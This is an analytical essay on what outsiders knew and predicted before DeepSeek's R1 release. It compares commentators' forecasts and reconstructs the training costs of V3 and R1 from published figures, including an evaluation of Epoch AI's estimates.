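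Two writers paid more attention to the hidden reasoning model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noted in *DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model* that DeepSeek had used an "internal o1-style reasoning model" to produce training data. He thought V3 had exceeded expectations and that people should plan for DeepSeek to keep producing strong work. But he also reported less favorable results. On one user's private test of 10,000 short instructions, V3 scored 51.7%, about the same as GPT-4o and well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.9%. On another private benchmark, it came 22nd. Mowshowitz concluded that V3 was plausibly as good as GPT-4o but not as good as Sonnet.

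Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, came closest to a forecast. He wrote *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* for Interconnects after using V3 for a week, days or weeks before R1 came out. He reasoned that if a model as good as V3 had learned partly from R1, R1 was more likely to be "the real deal". He also expected many teams to reproduce what OpenAI had done with o1 at a tenth of the cost, now that they knew it was possible. Both predictions were right in direction. But he did not say that DeepSeek would match o1, or when, and his readers could not have known how soon R1 would be released.

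The table separates what these writers thought of DeepSeek's methods from what they expected of a rival to o1 and of the public response.

| Writer and date | DeepSeek's methods | A DeepSeek rival to o1 | The public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, 7 May 2024 | V2 paper probably the best of the year | No forecast; OpenAI had not yet shown o1 | Sketched a threat to OpenAI, then disowned it |
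| Thorbecke, June 2024 | Reported that Coder V2 had impressed the tech world | No forecast; OpenAI had not yet shown o1 | No forecast |
| ChinaTalk, late 2024 | A series of impressive breakthroughs | Reported the preview as already ahead of o1 | No forecast |
| Mowshowitz, 31 December 2024 | Excellent engineering | Knew of an internal model; expected more strong work | Discussed regulation and export controls, not markets |
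| Lambert, early January 2025 | Extremely efficient training | Thought R1 was probably good; expected many cheap copies of o1 | No forecast |

Most people watching DeepSeek were impressed that it could do more with less, which is different from expecting it to catch up with OpenAI's newest kind of model. The preview had given them reason to expect that too, but people wrote far more about V3's cost.

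### How far behind did people think China was?

Liang himself gave the most useful estimate. In the July interview, he mentioned the common view that Chinese AI was one or two years behind the United States, though he thought the real gap was between originality and imitation. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power, a factor of two because their models and training methods were less efficient and another factor of two because they used data less efficiently.

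A fourfold gap can be converted into time using the rate at which the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later guessed that it falls about fourfold each year, and a 2020 paper by his team had measured 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. The gap therefore equals one year at the faster rate and about 2.7 years at the slower one, so Liang's two estimates are roughly consistent. An outsider could have made the same check in 2024 using their own estimate of the rate.

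Other estimates were vaguer. In October 2023, a guest on ChinaTalk predicted that China would lag "for a while", partly because of burdensome regulation and partly because many Chinese entrepreneurs did not seem to want to build globally dominant models. The guest later admitted the mistake in a comment that ChinaTalk published, explaining that it is easier to catch up to something known to be possible than to do it first. Mowshowitz wrote at the end of 2024 that China did not have top-level large frontier models, but that it was hard to know exactly where the country stood.

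R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, far less than one or two years. Reasoning models were a special case, though. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1, Amodei argued that RL for reasoning was so new that companies could still make large gains with little money, so for a while any company with a strong pretrained model could catch up. He estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind comparable American models. OpenAI had also demonstrated o3, a much stronger successor to o1, before R1 was released, so R1 trailed the best model anyone had shown by more than it trailed o1.

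These estimates are of different things, and Amodei had an interest in showing that American companies were still ahead. But a lag of well under a year has held up. Thorbecke (2026), in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*, reported that a US government institute put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models in the spring of 2026 and found that the gap was widening. In 2024, the estimate of one or two years was somewhat too long for general models and much too long for reasoning models. The quick arrival of DeepSeek's preview gave outsiders a reason to shorten that estimate.

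### Those who knew and still missed the reaction

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a newsletter about the strategy of technology companies, covered R1 on 21 January, the day after its release. He thought the two most important points were that the model had learned to reason through RL alone and that distillation was powerful. He also mentioned the low cost and the chip restrictions. On 27 January he wrote that he stood by all of it, but that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the wider debate, especially about the United States and China.

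Thompson had made the same mistake before. In September 2023 Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Thompson had already written about a similar chip that SMIC made a year earlier, so the alarm in Washington surprised him. He believes that alarm led to a dramatic tightening of the chip rules. Both times he had understood the technology and assumed that others did too. In January 2025 he thought the biggest thing he had missed was how many people believed China was bad at software.

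Thompson's admission is unusually good evidence because he knew the company, understood the methods, had read the R1 paper and wrote about it before the market fell. So reading DeepSeek's papers would not have told outsiders how the public would respond. To predict that, they would have needed to know what other people had not read. He also admitted that V3's low training cost had been "a big surprise" to him.

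Liang had a similar experience in May 2024, when the price he had set for V2 started a price war among Chinese companies. He told his interviewers that this was "very surprising" because he had not expected people to be so sensitive to price.

Amodei thought the public had reacted to the wrong model. V3 was "the real innovation", he wrote, and should have made people take notice a month earlier, as Anthropic "certainly did". He found R1 much less interesting as engineering because it added a second stage of training to V3 and essentially replicated o1. One section of Mowshowitz's review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, is titled "v3 Implies r1". Amodei's argument is persuasive, but he published it after the release. Most of its premises were public by the end of December: V3 was strong, o1 had shown that RL could produce reasoning, and the preview had shown that DeepSeek could do it. Clark's comments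 on V2 make it believable that people at Anthropic were paying attention, but they do not show that anyone there expected R1 to match o1 in January.

### Should nobody have been caught off guard?

Angelo Calvello, the founder of a consulting firm, argued in an opinion article for Institutional Investor that R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard". He pointed out that DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before January, that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had listed its work since December 2023, and that Reddit users, Bloomberg and the Financial Times had all praised it in 2024. He thought Americans were surprised because they believed their lead was insurmountable, capital alone would protect it, and export controls would hold China back. He cited a report that the head of one prominent AI company, when asked at a private dinner what protected it from competitors, said nobody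 else had raised as many billions.

Calvello is right that the company was not hidden. An equity analyst who covered AI in January 2025 and had never heard of DeepSeek was not doing the job well. But his evidence doesn't support the stronger claim about R1. The comments he quotes all date from mid-2024, before OpenAI had shown o1, so none of them could have predicted a rival to it. One, from an obscure blog, called DeepSeek "a game-changer" that would play "a crucial role in shaping the future of AI", which could be said of almost any new model. He does not mention the November preview, which would have been his best evidence.

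He also misreads DeepSeek himself, writing that the company claimed to have developed both of its new models with $6 million of computing power. Reading the V3 paper, one of the public documents he says people should have been reading, would have corrected this.

People who had read the papers closely were better informed about DeepSeek, but they were surprised too. Lambert described many details of V3 as "shocking and extremely unexpected" and wrote that DeepSeek had gone further than many experts had predicted. Mowshowitz said that V3 exceeded expectations. Their surprise was smaller than the market's, came a month sooner, and concerned how efficiently DeepSeek trained its models.

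### How many other companies looked as promising?

In 2024 an outsider had to choose among many developers, so the signs that pointed to DeepSeek were harder to pick out than they are now. According to the July interview, seven Chinese startups were building large models, and Liang expected two or three of the other six to survive. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were also competing, with far more money. Lambert thought that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was probably still underrated even after V3, and said that many would have expected Meta to win among open models. At the end of December, Mowshowitz quoted a list of Chinese companies said to be the best at video generation, speech or AI in phones and cars, which named ByteDance as the strongest overall. He was sceptical of the list but could not rule it out.

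DeepSeek was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100 chips, and the only one of the seven startups that did research without also building consumer products. It had changed the basic design of its models while most Chinese companies copied Meta's. After V2, a careful analyst would have ranked it near the top for technical originality, but might have worried that it had no plan to make money and no outside investors.

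Predicting that some Chinese company would soon match o1 would have been easier than predicting which one. Suppose an analyst in the autumn of 2024 had given each of the seven startups and four giants an illustrative 10% chance of doing so within six months. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. The chances were not independent, because all eleven companies faced the same chip restrictions and could learn from the same papers, so the probability would be lower. Even so, an analyst could have thought each company unlikely to succeed and still expected at least one to do so.

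A customer choosing a model or an investor buying shares in one startup needed to know which company would succeed. A government worried about China's progress, or an investor in Nvidia, could have acted on the general forecast alone. Another of these companies, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, had a similar success in November 2025, when it released an open reasoning model that ranked second on one widely used index, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ahead of DeepSeek (Thorbecke, 2025, *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*).

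## What did the figure of 5.6 million dollars measure?

The $5.6 million was the assumed cost of renting the chips for V3's final training run. DeepSeek published every number behind it on 26 December 2024, so outsiders had a month to work out what the figure meant before Nvidia's shares fell.

### Rebuilding the figure

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek gave the speed of the run. Its 2,048 H800 chips needed 3.7 days to train the model on a trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU-hours (2,048 × 24 × 3.7). The rest is multiplication and addition:

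180,000 × 14.8 trillion tokens = 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours in all

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 GPU hours. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the pretrained model into one that answers questions took 5,000, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster.

Buying the chips would have taken far more cash than renting them. At the $30,000 per H100 that Lambert used in his post on Interconnects, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The rental price covers less than two months' use of chips that last for years, so it is a reasonable way to price a run but a poor guide to what a newcomer must spend to attempt one.

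DeepSeek said the total covered "only the official training" of V3. It excluded other work, including ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to find out how much it contributes.

### Could 2.8 million hours have been enough?

After R1 came out, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, tested the claim by working out how much arithmetic the model must have needed:

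FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The 6 is an approximation. To process a token, a chip does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI rounded the answer to 3 × 10²⁴.

At full speed, the cluster's 2,048 chips could have done about 1.46 × 10²⁵ operations in 55 days, using Epoch AI's assumption that each chip could do 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing the operations used in training by this maximum gives a utilisation of about 23%. If DeepSeek had claimed far too few hours, the utilisation would have come out implausibly high, but 23% is unremarkable. Epoch AI called the reported numbers "if anything high" for a model of this design.

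Epoch AI therefore asked why the run had cost so much, and found that the likely reason was communication between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts sit on other chips. Each transfer carries 7,168 16-bit numbers, so sending tokens to the experts moves about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run. Over the slower links between servers, that would take the cluster more than 11 days. The results must then travel back, and training repeats the traffic in reverse, so communication could have taken longer than the 55 days of the run. DeepSeek avoided this partly by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, which let the chips use the faster links inside each server more often.

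DeepSeek published more detail in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025). The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take just over 54 days, which matches the reported pretraining hours to within about 0.1%. DeepSeek's utilisation figure of about 39% has a different denominator from Epoch AI's 23%, because DeepSeek compared its speed with the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek also had a faster version of the H800 than Epoch AI had assumed. With the right chip and the 8-bit peak, Epoch AI's method gives about 17%. Its mistake about the chip did not affect the FLOP count, and correcting it makes the reported hours easier to believe.

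A second outside check comes close to DeepSeek's numbers, but the match may be partly luck. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost model uses the Chinchilla rule of thumb, that a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and applies it to all 671 billion of V3's parameters to get 13.4 trillion tokens. But the rule came from models that use every parameter for every token. Applied to the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token, it would give 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the number DeepSeek reported.

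### Which numbers rest on DeepSeek's word?

Amodei took the $6 million at face value, but he added in a footnote that outsiders could verify the size of the model and could not verify the number of tokens. The inputs compare as follows:

| Input | Reported value | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | Count them in the downloaded weights |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | Work them out from the published configuration |
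| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | Compare with similar models |
| Chips and time | 2,048 H800s for about 55 days | Test whether they fit the arithmetic |
| Price | $2 per GPU-hour | Substitute another price |

Epoch AI counted V3's parameters from its configuration file. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, which makes about 654 billion parameters. For each token, the router selects 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion parameters. Another 17 billion or so parameters, outside the experts, are always in use, so about 37 billion are active for each token.

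The token count is the weak point, because the cost rises in proportion to it and nobody can tell from a finished model how many tokens it was trained on. The reported number is at least ordinary, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, on about 15 trillion. DeepSeek also could not have understated its token count by much without misreporting the hours too. If the run used 2,048 chips for 55 days, training on 50% more tokens would have required a chip utilisation of about 34%, and training on three times as many would have required nearly 70%.

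An outsider could also estimate the cost without using DeepSeek's hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s and a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. On those assumptions, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. So $5.6 million was a plausible price for the run, and even $12 million is much less than the sums that people compared it with.

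### What were people comparing it with?

The fair comparison is with other models' final training runs, measured in GPU-hours. The table uses Meta's published hours for Llama and figures that *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collected for the other three. Apertus, a Swiss public model, and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, were released after V3.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Final-run GPU-hours |
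|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.8 million (H100) |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 million (H200) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million (H800) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 billion | Not disclosed | 2.1 million (H100) |

On the day of V3's release, Willison pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B had used 11 times as many GPU-hours. By Epoch AI's formula, Llama also needed 11 times as much arithmetic, because it uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek and Meta therefore got about the same amount of arithmetic from each GPU-hour, which is to DeepSeek's credit because the H800 has slower links. But V3's saving in GPU-hours came almost entirely from its sparse design. It was a real saving only because V3 was at least as good as Llama, which is why *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the two models as a case study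 in how better algorithms can replace computing power.

At $2 per GPU-hour, training gpt-oss would have cost OpenAI about $4.2 million, less than the figure for V3. People treated the V3 figure as DeepSeek's total spending, though nobody would assume that OpenAI spends only $4 million as a company.

Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* compared V3's $5.5 million with the billions of dollars OpenAI had raised by the time it released GPT-4, but immediately added that V3's full cost was much higher. The article also quotes an anonymous complaint, allegedly from a Meta employee, that each of dozens of "leaders" in Meta's AI group earned more than it had cost to train V3. The $5.6 million leaves out salaries, among other costs, so the complaint compared pay at Meta with chip rental at DeepSeek.

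In August 2025, the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* still called V3 cost-efficient because it took $5–6 million, compared with approximately $100 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of GPT-4o's cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two figures cover the same expenses.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim of 5.6 million dollars "misleading" on 28 January because it left out research and experiments. This was unfair, because DeepSeek had disclosed the omission in the same paragraph as the figure. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) more fairly criticised the headlines, comparing them to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

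### How much did the rest cost?

DeepSeek has described some of the experiments it excluded from the figure. Before training V3 in 8-bit arithmetic, it tested the method on models about the size of V2 and a smaller version of V2, training them on about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with ordinary 16-bit training. By Epoch AI's formula, one such run at V2's size takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the compute for V3's pretraining. The comparison needs two runs, so testing a single idea at that size would have added about 8%, and V3 contained many new ideas.

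Lambert estimated that the pretraining experiments behind V3 had probably used two to four times the reported computing power. At $2 an hour, they would add $11–22 million, for a total chip-time cost of $17–28 million. He based this on the common practice of training thousands of small models before a large one, and on his own team's experience of fine-tuning about 1,000 models to settle on one recipe. He put the cost of running DeepSeek for a year, including staff and hardware, closer to $500 million, but he didn't know whether the company owned or rented its chips, so that estimate is much less certain.

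Lambert's colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI later documented this kind of search in developing their own model. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses V3 as its example of how developers reduce training costs to a single dollar figure. At $2 per GPU-hour, the institute's own 32-billion-parameter model would come to $2.75 million, but the paper chose to report how long the work took. To make one decision in fine-tuning, how large a step to take at each update, the team tried four settings, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's post-training. The models and data differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of DeepSeek's actual spending, but it shows how much chip time a team can use before it starts the final run.

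Better evidence came in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the size of its published models, then divided that by the disclosed spending. Final runs made up 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. If V3's run was a similar share of DeepSeek's research computing, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

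This range is only a rough guide. It rests on estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, and DeepSeek trained several other models in 2024, so its computing bill for the year should have been higher. The evidence is also mixed on whether a company that follows others needs fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

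Even a full account of DeepSeek's spending would leave out research that other people had paid for. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 17 pretraining innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. Some of the most valuable took very little compute to develop. The published experiments that introduced the transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around one eighty-thousandth of the compute for V3's pretraining. Barnett's totals are lower bounds because they leave out failed attempts, but they still suggest that much of the cost of research is in staff and in ideas that didn't work, which published papers don't show.

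American companies also spend far more overall than they do on a single training run. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic's total spending in 2025, a later and much bigger year, was about $9.7 billion, according to an Epoch AI breakdown that drew on press reports. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with Sonnet's tens of millions is reasonable, but comparing one model's training cost with a whole company's spending is meaningless.

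### Was V3 cheaper than it should have been?

Amodei argued that the $5.6 million was normal, because the price of a given level of ability falls steadily. His argument can be written as a formula:

expected saving = (yearly fall in cost)^(years between the models) × (difference in quality)

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability fell fourfold each year. He also judged V3 to be about "2x" weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so a model of its ability would have cost half as much as they did at any given date. Over roughly a year, the two factors together would make an eightfold saving "on trend", and Amodei hinted that V3's saving was smaller than that.

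The fourfold rate holds up fairly well. Barnett, citing a 2024 study, estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and that the amount of computing hardware a dollar buys rises about 1.3-fold. Multiplied together, these give a rate of about 3.9. However, DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips, which date from 2022, so it may not have gained much from cheaper hardware, and threefold may be the fairer rate. Patel and colleagues also quoted fourfold, but for algorithms alone, and they attributed a tenfold figure to Amodei. Amodei's essay gives a yearly rate of fourfold, which he repeated, "give or take", in an interview with ChinaTalk. The essay uses tenfold for rare single discoveries and one comparison of prices.

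The time between the models is a weaker part of Amodei's argument. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet between 9 and 12 months before his essay, and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. Those dates put the models 7 to 10 months apart, less than the year he needed for a fourfold fall in cost. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in 7 to 10 months.

He gave no measurement for the difference in quality. He called the factor of two "quite generous" to DeepSeek, and Anthropic's tests may have supported him, but outsiders could not see them. The public evidence was mixed. On DeepSeek's benchmarks, V3 was ahead in mathematics and slightly behind Sonnet in software engineering. In the private tests that Mowshowitz collected, V3 was level with GPT-4o and well below Sonnet. For a comparison with GPT-4o, assuming no difference in quality would have been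 as defensible as assuming a factor of two.

The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Assumptions | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Amodei's: fourfold a year, one year apart, V3 half as good | 8 times |
| The same, but 7 to 10 months apart | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| Threefold a year, 7 to 10 months apart, V3 half as good | 3.8 to 5 times |
| Fourfold a year, 7 to 10 months apart, V3 equally good | 2.2 to 3.2 times |

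If "a few $10M's" means $20–40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much to train as V3. With Amodei's dates corrected, V3's cost was about on trend. If V3 was as good as the American models, it was ahead of trend by roughly a factor of two, or about half a year of progress. Neither result supports the popular idea that DeepSeek had made AI training almost free.

V3 looks much better against Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. A fourfold yearly improvement would predict a 1.8-fold saving over five months, but V3 used one-eleventh of Llama's GPU-hours. Both comparisons can be right if Meta was well behind the best American companies in efficiency, which is likely, since its model uses every parameter for every token. But Meta had published its GPU-hours, while Amodei declined to give an exact cost for Sonnet. Someone who trusted only published numbers in January 2025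 therefore had good grounds for thinking V3 exceptional, and would have had to take a competitor's word to see it as ordinary.

Amodei had two reasons to want V3 to look ordinary. He ran a company that competed with DeepSeek, and he wrote that his main goal in the essay was to defend export controls, which would be harder if a Chinese company had leapt ahead using restricted chips. But he also made concessions that didn't help his case, calling DeepSeek's engineering innovations "genuine and impressive" and saying that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in costs. Readers can redo his reasoning with their own numbers, so his interests matter mainly for the two inputs that only Anthropic could check, which are Sonnet's cost and how much better it was than V3.

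Epoch AI, which had no model of its own to defend, reached a similar view. It estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. With efficiency improving three- or fourfold a year, a six-month lead would cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.7 to 2, so the best American company could have trained a model as good as V3 for about $3 million. That estimate too depends on judgements about closed models whose developers had not published how much computing they used. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a gap of similar length in ability, rather than training cost. The best open-weight model, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks.

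## How close did outsiders come to the cost of training R1?

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek explained the training method but not its cost. The V3 report had given chips, hours and an assumed rental price, but outsiders had no such numbers for the step from V3 to R1 and had to estimate. DeepSeek published the cost eight months later, so this is a rare case in which anyone can check the estimates.

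### Epoch AI's estimate

Shortly after the release, Epoch AI estimated the arithmetic needed to train R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question and then learns from the scores, so the total is a product of six numbers:

FLOP = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

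8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³

The last factor is 8 here, compared with 6 in the formula for pretraining. Latent attention saves memory but adds arithmetic whenever the model writes a token. Epoch AI thought that at an average length of 4,000 tokens this would double the computation for writing, from 2 FLOP per parameter to 4. Learning from the finished answer takes another 4.

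Epoch AI read the number of steps and the average length from charts in the January paper. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI borrowed both from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation. It thought 512 questions per step was also quite plausible, which would have halved the result.

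Arithmetic becomes money through a formula that Epoch AI later set out in its comparison of training runs with research budgets:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Epoch AI assumed that RL had used the chips about as well as V3's pretraining, for which it had calculated a utilisation of 23%. At $2 an hour, this put the cost of RL at about $1 million. Epoch AI calculated that RL would have cost as much as pretraining only if utilisation had been around 5%, which it judged unrealistically low.

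Two calculations made the estimate of $1 million look reasonable. DeepSeek's public service produced R1's answers at about 50 tokens a second, and at that speed a run of 8,000 steps would take 7 to 8 days, which is a practical length. The run would also have produced about 2 trillion tokens, which would have cost $2.2 million at DeepSeek's full price for V3's output, or about $600,000 at its discounted price.

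All of this concerned R1-Zero. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples and ran more RL. Epoch AI considered doubling its estimate to cover the extra RL, but kept it at $1 million for everything after V3. Epoch thought this figure was about as likely to be too high as too low.

### What SemiAnalysis made of the missing number

On 31 January, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis interpreted the missing compute figure differently, writing that its absence was "not an accident". They thought R1 had needed a great deal of computing, especially to generate the worked examples for fine-tuning, and that DeepSeek had withheld the figure because it would show that the company owned more chips than its public story suggested.

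They gave no number, which makes their claim hard to check. Their reasoning relies on an assumed motive, and it works only if a company with nothing to hide would have published the figure. DeepSeek had published one for V3 a month earlier, so the omission was at least odd. But a company can also leave a number out to keep rivals guessing, or because nobody thought to include it.

SemiAnalysis reasoned similarly about another Chinese developer in June. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) noted that Alibaba's Qwen team had reported using fewer than 4,000 questions for one stage of RL but had given no number for the next. They concluded that the second number must be much larger and that the team had withheld it to look efficient. The same article called AI companies' spending on RL at the time "generally small" next to pretraining, which fits poorly with the suggestion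 that R1's RL would have revealed a hidden stock of chips.

*DeepSeek Debates* and Epoch AI's estimate were public within weeks of R1's release, but neither settled how much R1 cost to train. DeepLearning.AI's *How DeepSeek Did It*, written after DeepSeek had described its hardware choices in more detail, still listed the cost as unknown.

### The disclosure of September 2025

On 17 September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with a cost of $294,000 in its supplementary material. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the same material, including this breakdown:

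| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating data for fine-tuning | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hours match the number of chips multiplied by the running time, since 512 × 198 is 101,376 and 512 × 80 is 40,960. DeepSeek loosely describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days", but four full days would be 96 hours and add about $16,000.

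DeepSeek trained R1 on a quarter of the cluster it had used for V3, in about 5% as many GPU-hours. The final training runs for R1 and its base model cost about $5.9 million combined.

Several news reports got this wrong. A Reuters story carried by CTV News said DeepSeek trained R1 for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. That covers only the last line of work in the table and comes to $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour, not the $294,000 the story gave. The story also set the $294,000 beside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about the stage R1 had inherited from V3. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented $294,000 as the price of the whole model.

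Other outlets were more careful. The Decoder warned in *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* that the figure left out V3, but then put V3's cost at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, a range that makes sense only for total development cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature's news pages, added the roughly $6 million for the base model, but its subheading said that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000.

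### Marking the estimates

Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million for everything after V3 was 3.4 times too high. Its estimate for R1-Zero alone, the part it had calculated in detail, was about 5 times too high. That is a respectable result given that the paper left out a key input. Epoch correctly concluded that R1's RL had cost far less than V3's pretraining, and that the total was far below what American companies were thought to be spending.

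Epoch AI's estimate looks much less successful when its inputs are checked individually. According to the revised paper, R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of its 10,400 steps, while Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 per step. Over the whole run the model wrote 5.3 million answers, and Epoch AI's inputs imply 524 million, about 98 times as many. That error should have made the cost estimate about 100 times too high. It did not, so another error must have cancelled most of it.

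The estimate below is arithmetic on the published figures, not a finding by DeepSeek or Epoch AI. It needs the average length of R1-Zero's answers, which the paper shows only in a chart. But DeepSeek did publish the average length of the examples it used for fine-tuning in a later stage of R1. The mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens, the code examples 7,436, and all the reasoning examples together about 6,500. The last figure is a stand-in for R1-Zero's average, because the examples came from a different model in the same family and DeepSeek had kept only correct, readable answers. It is still plausible. Epoch AI estimated from the chart that answers averaged 4,000 tokens over roughly the first 8,000 steps. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length and the answers became much longer. If they averaged 16,000 tokens from then on, the average for the whole run would also be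 about 6,500.

With that length, R1-Zero wrote

5.3 million answers × 6,500 tokens ≈ 35 billion tokens

and, at Epoch AI's 8 FLOP per parameter,

35 billion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOP

At Epoch AI's figure for peak speed, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips could have done about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,376 GPU-hours. Training used about 1.9% of that, roughly a twelfth of the 23% utilisation that Epoch AI had assumed and well below the 5% that it had thought unrealistic.

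| | Epoch AI's estimate | Revised paper | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 | 128 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,000 | About 6,500 (inferred) | 0.6 |
| Total tokens written | 2.1 trillion | About 35 billion (calculated) | 60 |
| Utilisation | 23% | About 2% (calculated) | 12 |
| Cost of R1-Zero | About $1 million | $202,000 | 5 |

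Epoch AI overestimated the computation used to train R1 by a factor of about 60 and the efficiency of the chips by a factor of about 12. The second error partly offset the first, so its cost estimate was about five times too high.

The 1.9% is approximate, but plausible changes to the assumptions don't alter it much. If the average answer was only 4,000 tokens, utilisation was about 1.2%. Latent attention takes more compute as answers get longer, and GRPO also runs each answer through an earlier copy of the model to measure how far the new one has drifted. Allowing for both raises the figure to about 2.6%. To reach 5%, answers would have had to average more than 10,000 tokens over the whole run. Given Epoch AI's reading of the first 8,000 steps, that would mean an average of more than 30,000 in the rest. Correcting for DeepSeek's faster version of the H800 lowers the utilisation of both pretraining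 and RL by about a quarter, so the twelvefold gap between them doesn't change.

Better information would have made Epoch AI's estimate worse. If DeepSeek had stated the batch size in January and Epoch AI had kept its 23% figure, Epoch AI's method would have used the correct number of answers and tokens but put R1-Zero at about $17,000, a twelfth of the actual cost. Comparing the estimate with DeepSeek's prices would not have revealed the mistake, because 35 billion tokens would have cost $38,000 at the full price, less than a fifth of the actual cost.

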